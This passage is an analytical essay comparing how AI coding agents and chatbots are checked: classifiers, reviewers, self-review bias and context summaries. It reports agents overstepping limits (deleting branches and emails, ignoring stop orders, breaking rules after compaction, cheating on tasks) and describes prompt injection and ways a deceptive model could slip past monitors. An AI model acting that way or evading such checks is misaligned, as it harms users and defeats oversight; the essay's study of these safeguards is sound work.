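3. For other calls, the software prepares a trimmed transcript. It keeps the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, including the proposed one, and removes Claude's prose and everything the tools returned.
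4. The classifier reads this transcript and answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to lean toward blocking.
5. If the answer is to block, the classifier goes over the same transcript again and reasons before deciding.
6. If it still blocks the call, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops Claude and turns to the user.

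The classifier judges each call afresh, so it is stateless, although the software's count of blocks is a small running record.

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). Claude lists the branches on a shared server, selects some by a naming pattern and tries to delete them, explaining that nobody has used them for months. The classifier receives the request and the delete command, but not the explanation. Anthropic wants the classifier to block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

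Anthropic removes the tools' outputs for a different reason. A web page or file may contain instructions planted to take over the agent, an attack called prompt injection. These instructions can't influence a classifier that never sees them. Claude still reads the outputs, so a separate probe scans each one first and adds a warning if anything looks suspicious.

Claude's own words can still get back into the transcript when it delegates work to another agent. The second agent receives Claude's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier that trusts user messages would treat the instruction as the user's consent. Anthropic therefore checks the task when Claude hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. Anthropic runs another check when the second agent returns its results.

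### Accuracy and the comparison of views

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees and on real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but did more than the user would have approved. Anthropic also tested it on synthetic attempts to send data outside the user's environment.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
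|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also misses more of the calls that are dangerous. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block if errors are independent. When a call is blocked, Claude usually just has to find another way to do the task, but wrong blocks would be a serious problem if they ended the run.

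Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different parts of the transcript. When it put back Claude's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When it removed the user's messages as well and left only the tool calls, the miss rate was lowest, but the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to keep the user's messages and the tool calls.

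This supports hiding the assistant's words, but not very strongly, because Anthropic gave no figures for the alternatives and the test set was small. Anthropic offered two explanations for why the extra text hurt: it makes the transcript harder to read, and it gives the agent more room to influence the decision with its own framing. If the first explanation accounts for most of the harm, the benefit of hiding the words would come mainly from shortening the transcript rather than from making the checker more independent of the agent.

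### Compared with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. It justified the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) with a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

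The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. According to Anthropic, auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The study compares the classifier with human reviewers, not with the conversational model's own judgment. Claude played no part in choosing the dangerous commands, so the study doesn't show whether it would have refused to propose many of them or proposed and defended them. So the 89% isn't evidence that a separate check judges better than the model doing the work. Anthropic designed the study of its own product, though an outside vendor ran the sessions.

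The results also show that adding the human testers to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Both caught 137, and both missed 110. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100, so the errors overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. The testers still added little because they missed 910 of the 1,053 commands.

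The flat rate supports the premise that a separate check stays accurate in long sessions, at least ones of this length. Fifty requests may make a fairly short transcript once the software has removed the tools' outputs. The drop among people is harder to interpret. Testers who approved requests without reading them may have reached their fiftieth request sooner, so some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far. The study also measures only the share of dangerous commands each side caught, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%.

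Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval wear people down and that auto mode is the better choice, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, users chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

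### OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a check called Auto-review that separates the roles as auto mode does but hides less of the agent's text. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact transcript of the user's messages, the updates that Codex showed the user, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the action awaiting approval. OpenAI leaves out only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

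Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. The reviewer judges only requests to go beyond those limits. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer examined the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

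Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning, as the reviewer. Its recall, the share of harmful cases it denied, was 90.3% for overeager actions, 99.3% for three kinds of prompt injection and 96.1% on a difficult monitoring test. When they included all kinds of prompt injection, such as those aimed at deleting data, the 99.3% fell to 90.2%. They report that the extra misses mostly involved actions that weren't serious enough to deny.

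Comparing OpenAI's miss rate with auto mode's can't settle whether a checker should receive the agent's updates, because the two were measured on different kinds of data. OpenAI's 9.7% (a recall of 90.3%) comes from synthetic cases, while auto mode's 17% comes from 52 real ones. On synthetic data leaks, auto mode missed only 5.7%.

A direct comparison that Anthropic commissioned doesn't settle this either. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks worked on the three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But without these checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on the Claude models and 19.03% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while Auto-review's setup cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. The evaluators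 had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Trębacz and colleagues found in testing that the reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. The reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so hiding the agent's messages from it would not prevent that damage.

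### Leniency toward a model's own output

The conversational model could do the reviewing itself if it judged its own actions as strictly as anyone else's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked a model to rate the same action in two settings. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new context as part of the user's message. In the other, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. The shift for each action is

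Δ = rating as its own turn − rating in a new context

On a risk scale from 0 to 10, a negative Δ means the model was more lenient toward what looked like its own action.

Models were often more lenient when rating their own actions, especially bad ones. On coding tasks, the baseline ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively.

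In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written under the influence of a planted instruction. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 in a new context but at 0 when the leak was its own action. Large shifts toward stricter ratings also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings. When the code appeared in the user's message, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other, whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. The leniency was strongest when the model had produced the action earlier in the same context. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the leniency.

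This is good evidence for moving the review to a new context, but it doesn't show that the reviewer has to be a different model or that the agent's words have to be hidden. Khullar and colleagues note that copying the transcript and the action into a new context avoids the problem fairly easily. A developer could do that with the same model and the full transcript.

The finding also matters for Anthropic's self-assessment method, in which Claude answers questions about a conversation that is still in its context. Khullar and colleagues warn against such follow-up questions, which save computing but are less accurate. Leniency may explain some of the 22% of flagged conversations that self-assessment missed. But the self-assessment questions are mostly about whether the user requested something harmful, and a model is less likely to be lenient about the user's words than about its own.

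Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and didn't test sessions with many turns. In longer sessions, the bias could grow as the model makes more decisions it might defend, or fade as the action gets further back in the conversation.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing an agent's own judgment with a separate check. They gave a coding agent 102 ordinary requests to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. In one setup, called YoloFS, the agent received a summary of the changes after each command and had to undo any that were wrong. In another, a separate model received a report of the changes and decided whether to keep them before the agent could continue. Both setups ran inside Claude Code with the same agent, GLM-5.3-Flash.

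When the agent was responsible for undoing the damage, 35.3% of runs ended in harm, versus 6.9% with the separate model. The agent was able to undo damage but was weak at deciding that something had gone wrong. Three of the 66 runs in which it undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

This favors a separate judge, but the setups also differed in other ways. The separate reviewer was a different model, GPT-5.6-luna, and had to give an explicit verdict before the changes became permanent. Asking the agent the same question at the same point would show how much of the gap comes from having a separate judge.

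### Evidence that disappears with the hidden text

When tool outputs are removed, a classifier may be unable to tell where a detail came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123. Claude may have looked up the user's jobs and found that number, or it may have guessed. The classifier can't tell which, because it never receives the lookup's result. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against prompt injection.

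In other cases, even the full transcript may not contain the evidence. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that clears old build files and recompiles the project. A file in the project defines what the command does, so it deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code in another. They paired each of their 102 dangerous tasks with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. A checker that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two tasks apart.

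With Auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues had replaced its usual classifier model with GPT-5.6-luna, so the result applies more to the design than to the product. The same model did far better when it received a report of each command's effects. In the comparison with YoloFS, for example, 6.9% of runs with these reports ended in harm. Caper, the system that supplies the reports, first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and restores the earlier state if the classifier blocks the command.

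They also varied how much of the conversation the classifier in their own system received:

| Classifier's input | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the full dialogue led the classifier to block more commands, which prevented more harm but also stopped more safe commands. With the report, the command alone was enough, and adding the dialogue may have made the results worse, since harm occurred in eight tasks instead of one. The dialogue perhaps gave the classifier reasons to excuse what it found in the report. But the classifier hardly needed to know what the user wanted in these tasks, because every harmful tool destroyed a file that nobody had asked it to touch, whereas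 in ordinary work users do sometimes ask an agent to delete things.

A designer can therefore replace what the agent says about the world with facts that the software collects for itself. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether the code was going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The agent still cannot describe this context to the classifier in its own favor. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

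Software can record what a command did, but not why the agent chose it. When OpenAI's internal model worked around a scanner, a classifier that couldn't see the model's comments and reasoning would have had to infer the model's purpose from its actions. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that monitors shown only actions catch recent models less often than earlier ones, so this inference may be getting harder.

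Anthropic's answer is to use two kinds of monitor. One reads the actions without the reasoning, so a harmless-sounding explanation can't sway it. The other reads the reasoning and can catch a bad intention behind an action that looks ordinary. A model would have to get past both, but a second monitor can also add false alarms.

### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried several changes to the classifier's instructions, but each one's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

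Hiding the agent's words doesn't solve this problem, because the misleading evidence comes from the user. It can also make the problem worse. Suppose Claude asks, "Should I delete the remote branches too?" and the user replies "yes". The software removes Claude's question, so the classifier gets the "yes" without the question. It could then block an action that the user approved, or treat the reply as approval for something else.

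In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on ambiguous requests, where the user's goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk wasn't. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized actions, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

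Those two error rates give a balanced accuracy of (29.7% + 68.1%) / 2 = 48.9%, no better than chance. Ji and colleagues chose difficult cases and tested the system within days of its announcement, so the result doesn't contradict the 17% from Anthropic's real sessions. It suggests that the classifier's decisions are close to random when the user hasn't made the limits clear, so asking the user would be more sensible.

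The working model also has trouble with unclear consent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless tasks in two versions, with and without a statement of consent. Claude Code did more than it should in 0.0% of tasks with the statement and 17.1% without it, and other agents also did worse without it. If both the agent and its checker rely on the user to spell out the limits, they are likely to fail on the same vague requests.

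### When the model and its checker are related

Anthropic uses Claude models to check Claude, and OpenAI uses GPT models to check Codex. Related models learn from similar data and may overlook the same things. The two cases considered earlier, in which errors are either independent or identical, are the ends of a range. If the model lets through a share p of harmful requests, the checker misses a share q, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

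pq + ρ × √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )

When p and q are both 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of only 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times as much harm as independent errors would allow.

The counts in Anthropic's study of testers give a correlation of about 0.09 between people's errors and the classifier's. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the equivalent figure for their agents and checkers. To measure it, a company would need to test its agent and checker on the same harmful actions and count how many both accept.

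In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, the leniency was mostly limited to a model's own output, so a related model may be a fairly strict judge. However, they also cite earlier work in which models preferred text from other models in their family, which is some reason to expect the figure to be higher for related models.

Using a checker from another company doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Wu and colleagues' test of auto mode, the agent and the classifier came from different developers, and most of the hidden harm still got through. Two unrelated models will make the same mistake if neither receives the information that would reveal it.

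### When the reply is the action

These designs work for coding agents because an agent's commands are separate from its prose. In an ordinary chat the reply is the action, so the checker has to read at least the latest reply. A designer could still hide the assistant's earlier replies.

In the medication case, hiding the assistant's words would keep the checker from seeing any small concessions the model had already made. Those concessions might matter, since a chatbot's own delusional messages influenced its later replies for longer than the user's did. But the checker would still see the user's fifty turns of pleading. To hide those too, the designer would have to show the checker only the latest exchange, which is probably enough in this case.

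The ex-partner case benefits more from this design. Suppose the assistant's replies make up 350 of the 400 tokens in an average turn. Without the earlier replies, the 58-turn transcript shrinks from 23,200 tokens to 58 × 50 + 350 = 3,250. The shorter transcript still includes the rage on turn 4, with far less unrelated text around it.

In the novelist's session, the user's requests would still show that the user and the model are writing a thriller. But the model drafted much of the book, and those drafts would be missing from the checker's input. If the user's last message is "yes, use the second version, but make him sound angrier", the input won't show who "he" is or what the second version contained.

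## Summaries in place of the full conversation

Summarizing a conversation changes it more than removing the assistant's replies, which leaves the rest as the user wrote it. A model rewrites the session and selects what is important enough to keep. Whether the summary is reliable enough for a safety decision depends on which model wrote it, what it was instructed to keep, and who reads it.

Most summaries in long sessions are work summaries, which help the model continue its work. The model usually writes them itself, with instructions to record the goal, progress and next steps, and then works from them. A safety summary records earlier facts that could change the right response to a later request. Several research groups have measured what information work summaries lose. Safety summaries are newer, and the main figures on them come from OpenAI, which introduced them in ChatGPT.

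### How compaction works

An agent's software usually compacts the conversation at a set limit, such as 95% of the context window, by replacing older text with a summary that the model receives from then on. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in Codex, Claude Code and several other agents. The next compaction summarizes text that includes the previous summary, so a fact missing from one summary can't return in the next unless somebody repeats it.

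Agents often keep the full transcript in storage, so they could write a new summary from it for each question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary. With Claude Fable 5, reading the history costs $8, and writing the summary costs $5 and takes about 26 minutes.

Carrying an old summary forward avoids this expense, but the model then has to write the summary without knowing what the user will ask next. Tirmazi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a well-studied communication problem in which one person has the data, another has a question about it, and the first may send only one message, without knowing the question. For any set of possible questions and any error rate, the shortest summary that works is exactly as long as the shortest message that works. A short note can record whether the user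 ever mentioned a former partner, but it can't contain the answer to everything somebody might later ask about 58 turns.

Knowing the question in advance doesn't guarantee a good summary either. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether particular items were on the list. Answers based on the summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, made far fewer errors at the same size. This is an extreme test, since few conversations contain 15,000 equally important facts, but it shows how much a fluent summary can lose.

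### An inbox agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. According to her account, quoted by Willison, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Yue reported that the agent lost her instruction in the process and began clearing out old email.

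Compaction explains only part of what went wrong. Yue sent three orders to stop within about two minutes, and the agent kept going after each one. Those messages were new, so losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that she said she might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* likewise attributes the explanation to Yue.

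In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction alone could cause such a failure. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user told the agent to carry on but approved no deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

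The summary included the instruction to wait in 25 sessions and omitted it in the other 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%).

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which is still a lot for an agent with a clear order to wait. The rest of the summary may explain the remaining deletions. In one session, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails, so the repeated instruction would have contradicted the agent's own description of its job. A summary of the medication case could create a similar problem by recording "stop the medication" as the plan. Without the user's fifty turns of pleading, the plan would look like something the user and the model had agreed on.

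### What happens when a rule goes missing

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a similar test on seven models from different developers. Each session gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and finally a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, for example by reading the recipient's address, so the main results don't depend on an AI judge.

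The experiment ran 1,323 episodes, covering nine rules and seven conditions with three repetitions for each model. With the rule in context, no model broke it in 189 episodes. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. When the models had never received the rule, 47% of episodes included an action it would have forbidden.

The effect varied widely between models. After compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash broke one 4% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 each broke one 59% of the time. DeepSeek's rate was 37% without any rule, so Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But DeepSeek's two rates represent 16 violations in 27 episodes and 10 in 27, a difference that could be due to chance.

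Chen then had an AI judge check whether the rule survived in summaries from five of the models. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary didn't. Some of these episodes included text planted to interfere with the summary, so the 38% doesn't describe ordinary compaction alone. Pairs of AI judges also agreed only 62% to 83% of the time on whether a summary still contained the rule, but the large difference appeared with every judge that gave usable answers.

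Chen used GLM-5.1 to test whether the models broke the rules because of the long stretch of work, as in Gamage's experiment, where rules lost influence as text accumulated. GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left the rule out, and never when the rule was added back to the same summary.

In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table gives the share of episodes in which the acting model broke the rule, with 15 episodes for each combination:

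| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acting | GLM-5.1 acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main experiment came from its summaries. When it had to work from DeepSeek's or Claude's, it broke the rule about half the time. The choice of summary writer affected violations more than the choice of acting model. Averaged over the three acting models, violation rates ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the three writers, they ranged from 29% with Claude acting to 55% with DeepSeek acting. Chen concludes that violations follow the model that writes the summary and not the model that acts. That is a little too strong, because DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of DeepSeek's own episodes but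 only 33% of Claude's. A company that tests its model only with the full history would miss how summaries can lead it to break the rule.

The kind of rule mattered just as much. Five of the nine rules were local ones that a company might set, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points on average. The other four were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. Models often refuse requests to break these norms even without a rule, so losing the rule changes little.

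This is fairly reassuring about the conversational model's own safety judgment, since compaction doesn't change what the model learned in training. But limits set only during the session can be lost if the summary leaves them out. Suppose a user who is trying to give up gambling tells a chatbot on the first day never to discuss betting odds with them, whatever they say later. Discussing odds is normally harmless, so if a summary drops this request, the model's training probably won't lead it to avoid the topic.

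Shorter summaries lose more rules. As Chen cut the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Fifteen words are barely enough to state a task, but even the 300-word summaries lost about one rule in eight. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

Chen found the same failure in software that developers already use. With DeepSeek as the acting model, agents broke the rule in 13 of 20 runs with a summarizing memory built in LangGraph and in 19 of 20 with LangMem's summarizer. In AutoGen, a setting that keeps only the most recent messages always removed the rule, and the agent broke it every time.

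### Which instructions summaries keep

A developer who tests compaction by how well the agent finishes its task may not notice any of this. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents work for hours on tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program, and forced compaction at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The timing did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex clearly scored lower when compaction came early, with 0.38 on the research papers at the earliest point and about 0.60 at later ones.

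The program-building task also had three rules against cheating. The agent couldn't copy the original program, use the internet, or submit something that merely wrapped the original. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

If every summary had the same 31% chance of dropping each remaining rule, about 2.9 of the three rules would be missing by the tenth summary. The actual losses grew more slowly, perhaps because the models differ so much. On average, a summary by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the rules, one by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and one by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

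Salle and colleagues can't show that the missing rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. The cheating may even have caused the omission, since an agent that is breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in its summary.

They then looked at 44 real coding sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, and extracted 269 instructions that users gave before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second AI judge. The losses were very uneven:

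| Kind of instruction | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the rules about how to do the task, but it needs them to do the task correctly. A coding agent can recover much of the other missing information by rereading its files, but a file doesn't record that the user said not to change it.

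The summarizers Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of only 17% of users' standing instructions, compared with 81% in the real Claude Code sessions. One reason is that Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open-weight models. Another is that they inserted an instruction into the first message and followed it with about 100,000 tokens from other sources. In the chat version, each session joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer might have treated an early instruction as part of a finished subject, even though its wording covered the whole session. But unrelated text can't explain all of the loss. When Wang and colleagues tested 126 real requirements from software projects in the coding sessions they belonged to, no summarizer kept more than 28.6%.

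In one type of agent session, the best open-weight summarizer kept about 90% of the instructions when the session had 10,000 tokens, but under 40% at 100,000. Summarizers generally kept instructions near the end of the session more often than those near the start. Users can help a little by calling an instruction important, which raised the share one summarizer kept from 9% to 22%.

### Rules kept outside the summary

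The simplest remedy is to exempt the rules from summarizing. Chen's version, called constraint pinning, copies each rule into a separate store and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, under 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested three models on 84 permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. With the rule pinned, the agents carried out 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in the uncompacted history.

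A developer's rules often have this protection already, because many systems leave the system prompt unchanged when they compact a conversation. In Chen's test, compaction did not weaken rules in the system prompt, but it raised violations by 50 points for rules from the user and 45 points for rules from the agent's memory. The user's limits therefore need protection most.

Software could also keep the oldest turn of every session. This prevented all violations in Chen's test, but only because the rule was always in that turn. This method wouldn't save something the user said on turn 20.

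Wang and colleagues built a register that doesn't depend on position. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and copies any standing instruction into a list, which the software adds to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. The researchers also gave another model a choice between one action that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The model chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% with the ordinary summary, which is close to chance. Telling the ordinary summarizer to look for such instructions helped much less, and it still kept under 40% of them in the chat sessions. Yang and colleagues' monitors also improved when one model extracted the relevant facts before another judged them, so a separate extraction step seems worthwhile.

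Both methods need an instruction that the software can recognize and quote. Chen excludes implicit constraints for this reason. But a safety decision also depends on much that isn't an instruction, such as an outburst, a diagnosis or the name of someone the user resents.

### From agents to checkers

The studies by Chen, by Wang and colleagues, and by Salle and colleagues all concern models that act on summaries or answer questions from them. None gave a summary to a separate checker and measured its verdicts. Applying their results to checkers is therefore an inference, and some parts of it are more reliable than others.

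The information losses Chen found should also affect a checker that reads a summary, because whatever the summary omits is missing for every reader. The violation rates should not carry over, because Chen's agents broke rules that compaction had removed, whereas a checker's safety policy is in its own instructions, outside the session. The checker would still have a rule against helping someone track down a former partner, but the summary might omit the remark that makes the rule relevant.

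Summaries are riskier for a coding agent's checker, because what the agent may do depends on what the user allowed. Auto mode's classifier, for example, uses the user's messages to decide whether an action has consent. If it received a summary instead, it would often lack instructions it needs, such as "don't touch the payments folder". Software can avoid this by giving the checker the user's original messages from storage, even after the working model has switched to a summary.

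Using the original messages would also keep the checker independent of the agent. The agent usually writes the summary, so a checker that reads it relies on the agent's account of what the user wanted. An honest mistake in that account, such as changing "suggest deletions" to "delete", could lead both the agent and the checker to approve the same wrong action.

Compaction also removes the conversational model's advantage of having the whole history. A checker that reads the stored transcript may then have more of the evidence than the model does.

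### OpenAI's safety summaries

Even the full transcript of a conversation doesn't include warning signs from earlier ones. A user may describe a wish to hurt someone in one chat, then ask an ordinary-looking question in another a week later. A model or checker that reads only the second chat has no reason for concern. OpenAI designed its safety summaries, short notes written by a separate safety-trained model, for this situation.

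The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are separate from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalize its replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much of the earlier conversation to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI hasn't said exactly how long it keeps each summary.

This design relies partly on a separate check and partly on the model's own judgment. A separate model selects the evidence for the note, and ChatGPT reads the note and decides what to do. This keeps the flexibility of in-context judgment, but drift in ChatGPT could still lead to a bad decision even when the note is good.

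OpenAI tested the updates on difficult cases that ran across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates for these results or for those on long single conversations, so the gains don't show how often ChatGPT still responds unsafely. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use the earlier context more carefully, so the gains can't all be attributed to the notes.

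OpenAI also rated the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy average could reflect frequent small slips or rarer serious errors, which would affect users very differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, notes would average about 4.34 if two-thirds scored 4 and the rest 5, or if five in six scored 5 and the rest 1.

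The ratings also don't cover warning signs that never led to a summary. To find those, OpenAI would need to take conversations in which experts see a serious risk and count how many produced a summary.

In ordinary conversations, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make ChatGPT worse for most people. But it is weak evidence about the few people who have a mistaken note, because their chats would hardly affect the average.

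### What a mistaken note could do

The most damaging error in a summary may be confusing who did what. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that a former partner has threatened to kill them, but the note records that the user talked about killing the former partner. A week later, the user asks how to find the former partner's current address to apply for a protective order. Relying on the note, ChatGPT might decline to help and urge the user to calm down, leaving a person in danger with worse help than they would have received without the note.

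Errors can also make a situation look safer than it is. A note might describe a serious remark about taking pills as a joke, or say that a friend is staying with the user when the friend has already left. ChatGPT could then be less careful than it would be with no note, because the question of whether the user is at risk seems settled.

A user who gets an odd response can point to what they wrote earlier in the same conversation, but in a later conversation they may not know that ChatGPT is being cautious because of a note. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the notes. Including a short quotation from the user would let ChatGPT check the note's wording against the source, but it would also store more of what the user said.

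Human reviewers could catch some of these mistakes. When OpenAI's systems flag an account or conversation for possible violence, trained staff assess it along with the surrounding conversation, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar review for each safety summary, and having staff read all of them would create a privacy problem.

Privacy is a concern even when a note is accurate. A record that someone has considered suicide or wanted to hurt a relative is among the most sensitive things a company can hold about a person. The notes' limited lifetime and narrow use reduce the risk, and a short note exposes less than a full transcript. But regular ChatGPT conversations stay in the user's history, so a safety summary adds to the stored record instead of replacing it. A user who wants less stored can use a temporary chat, which doesn't create memories,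 though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

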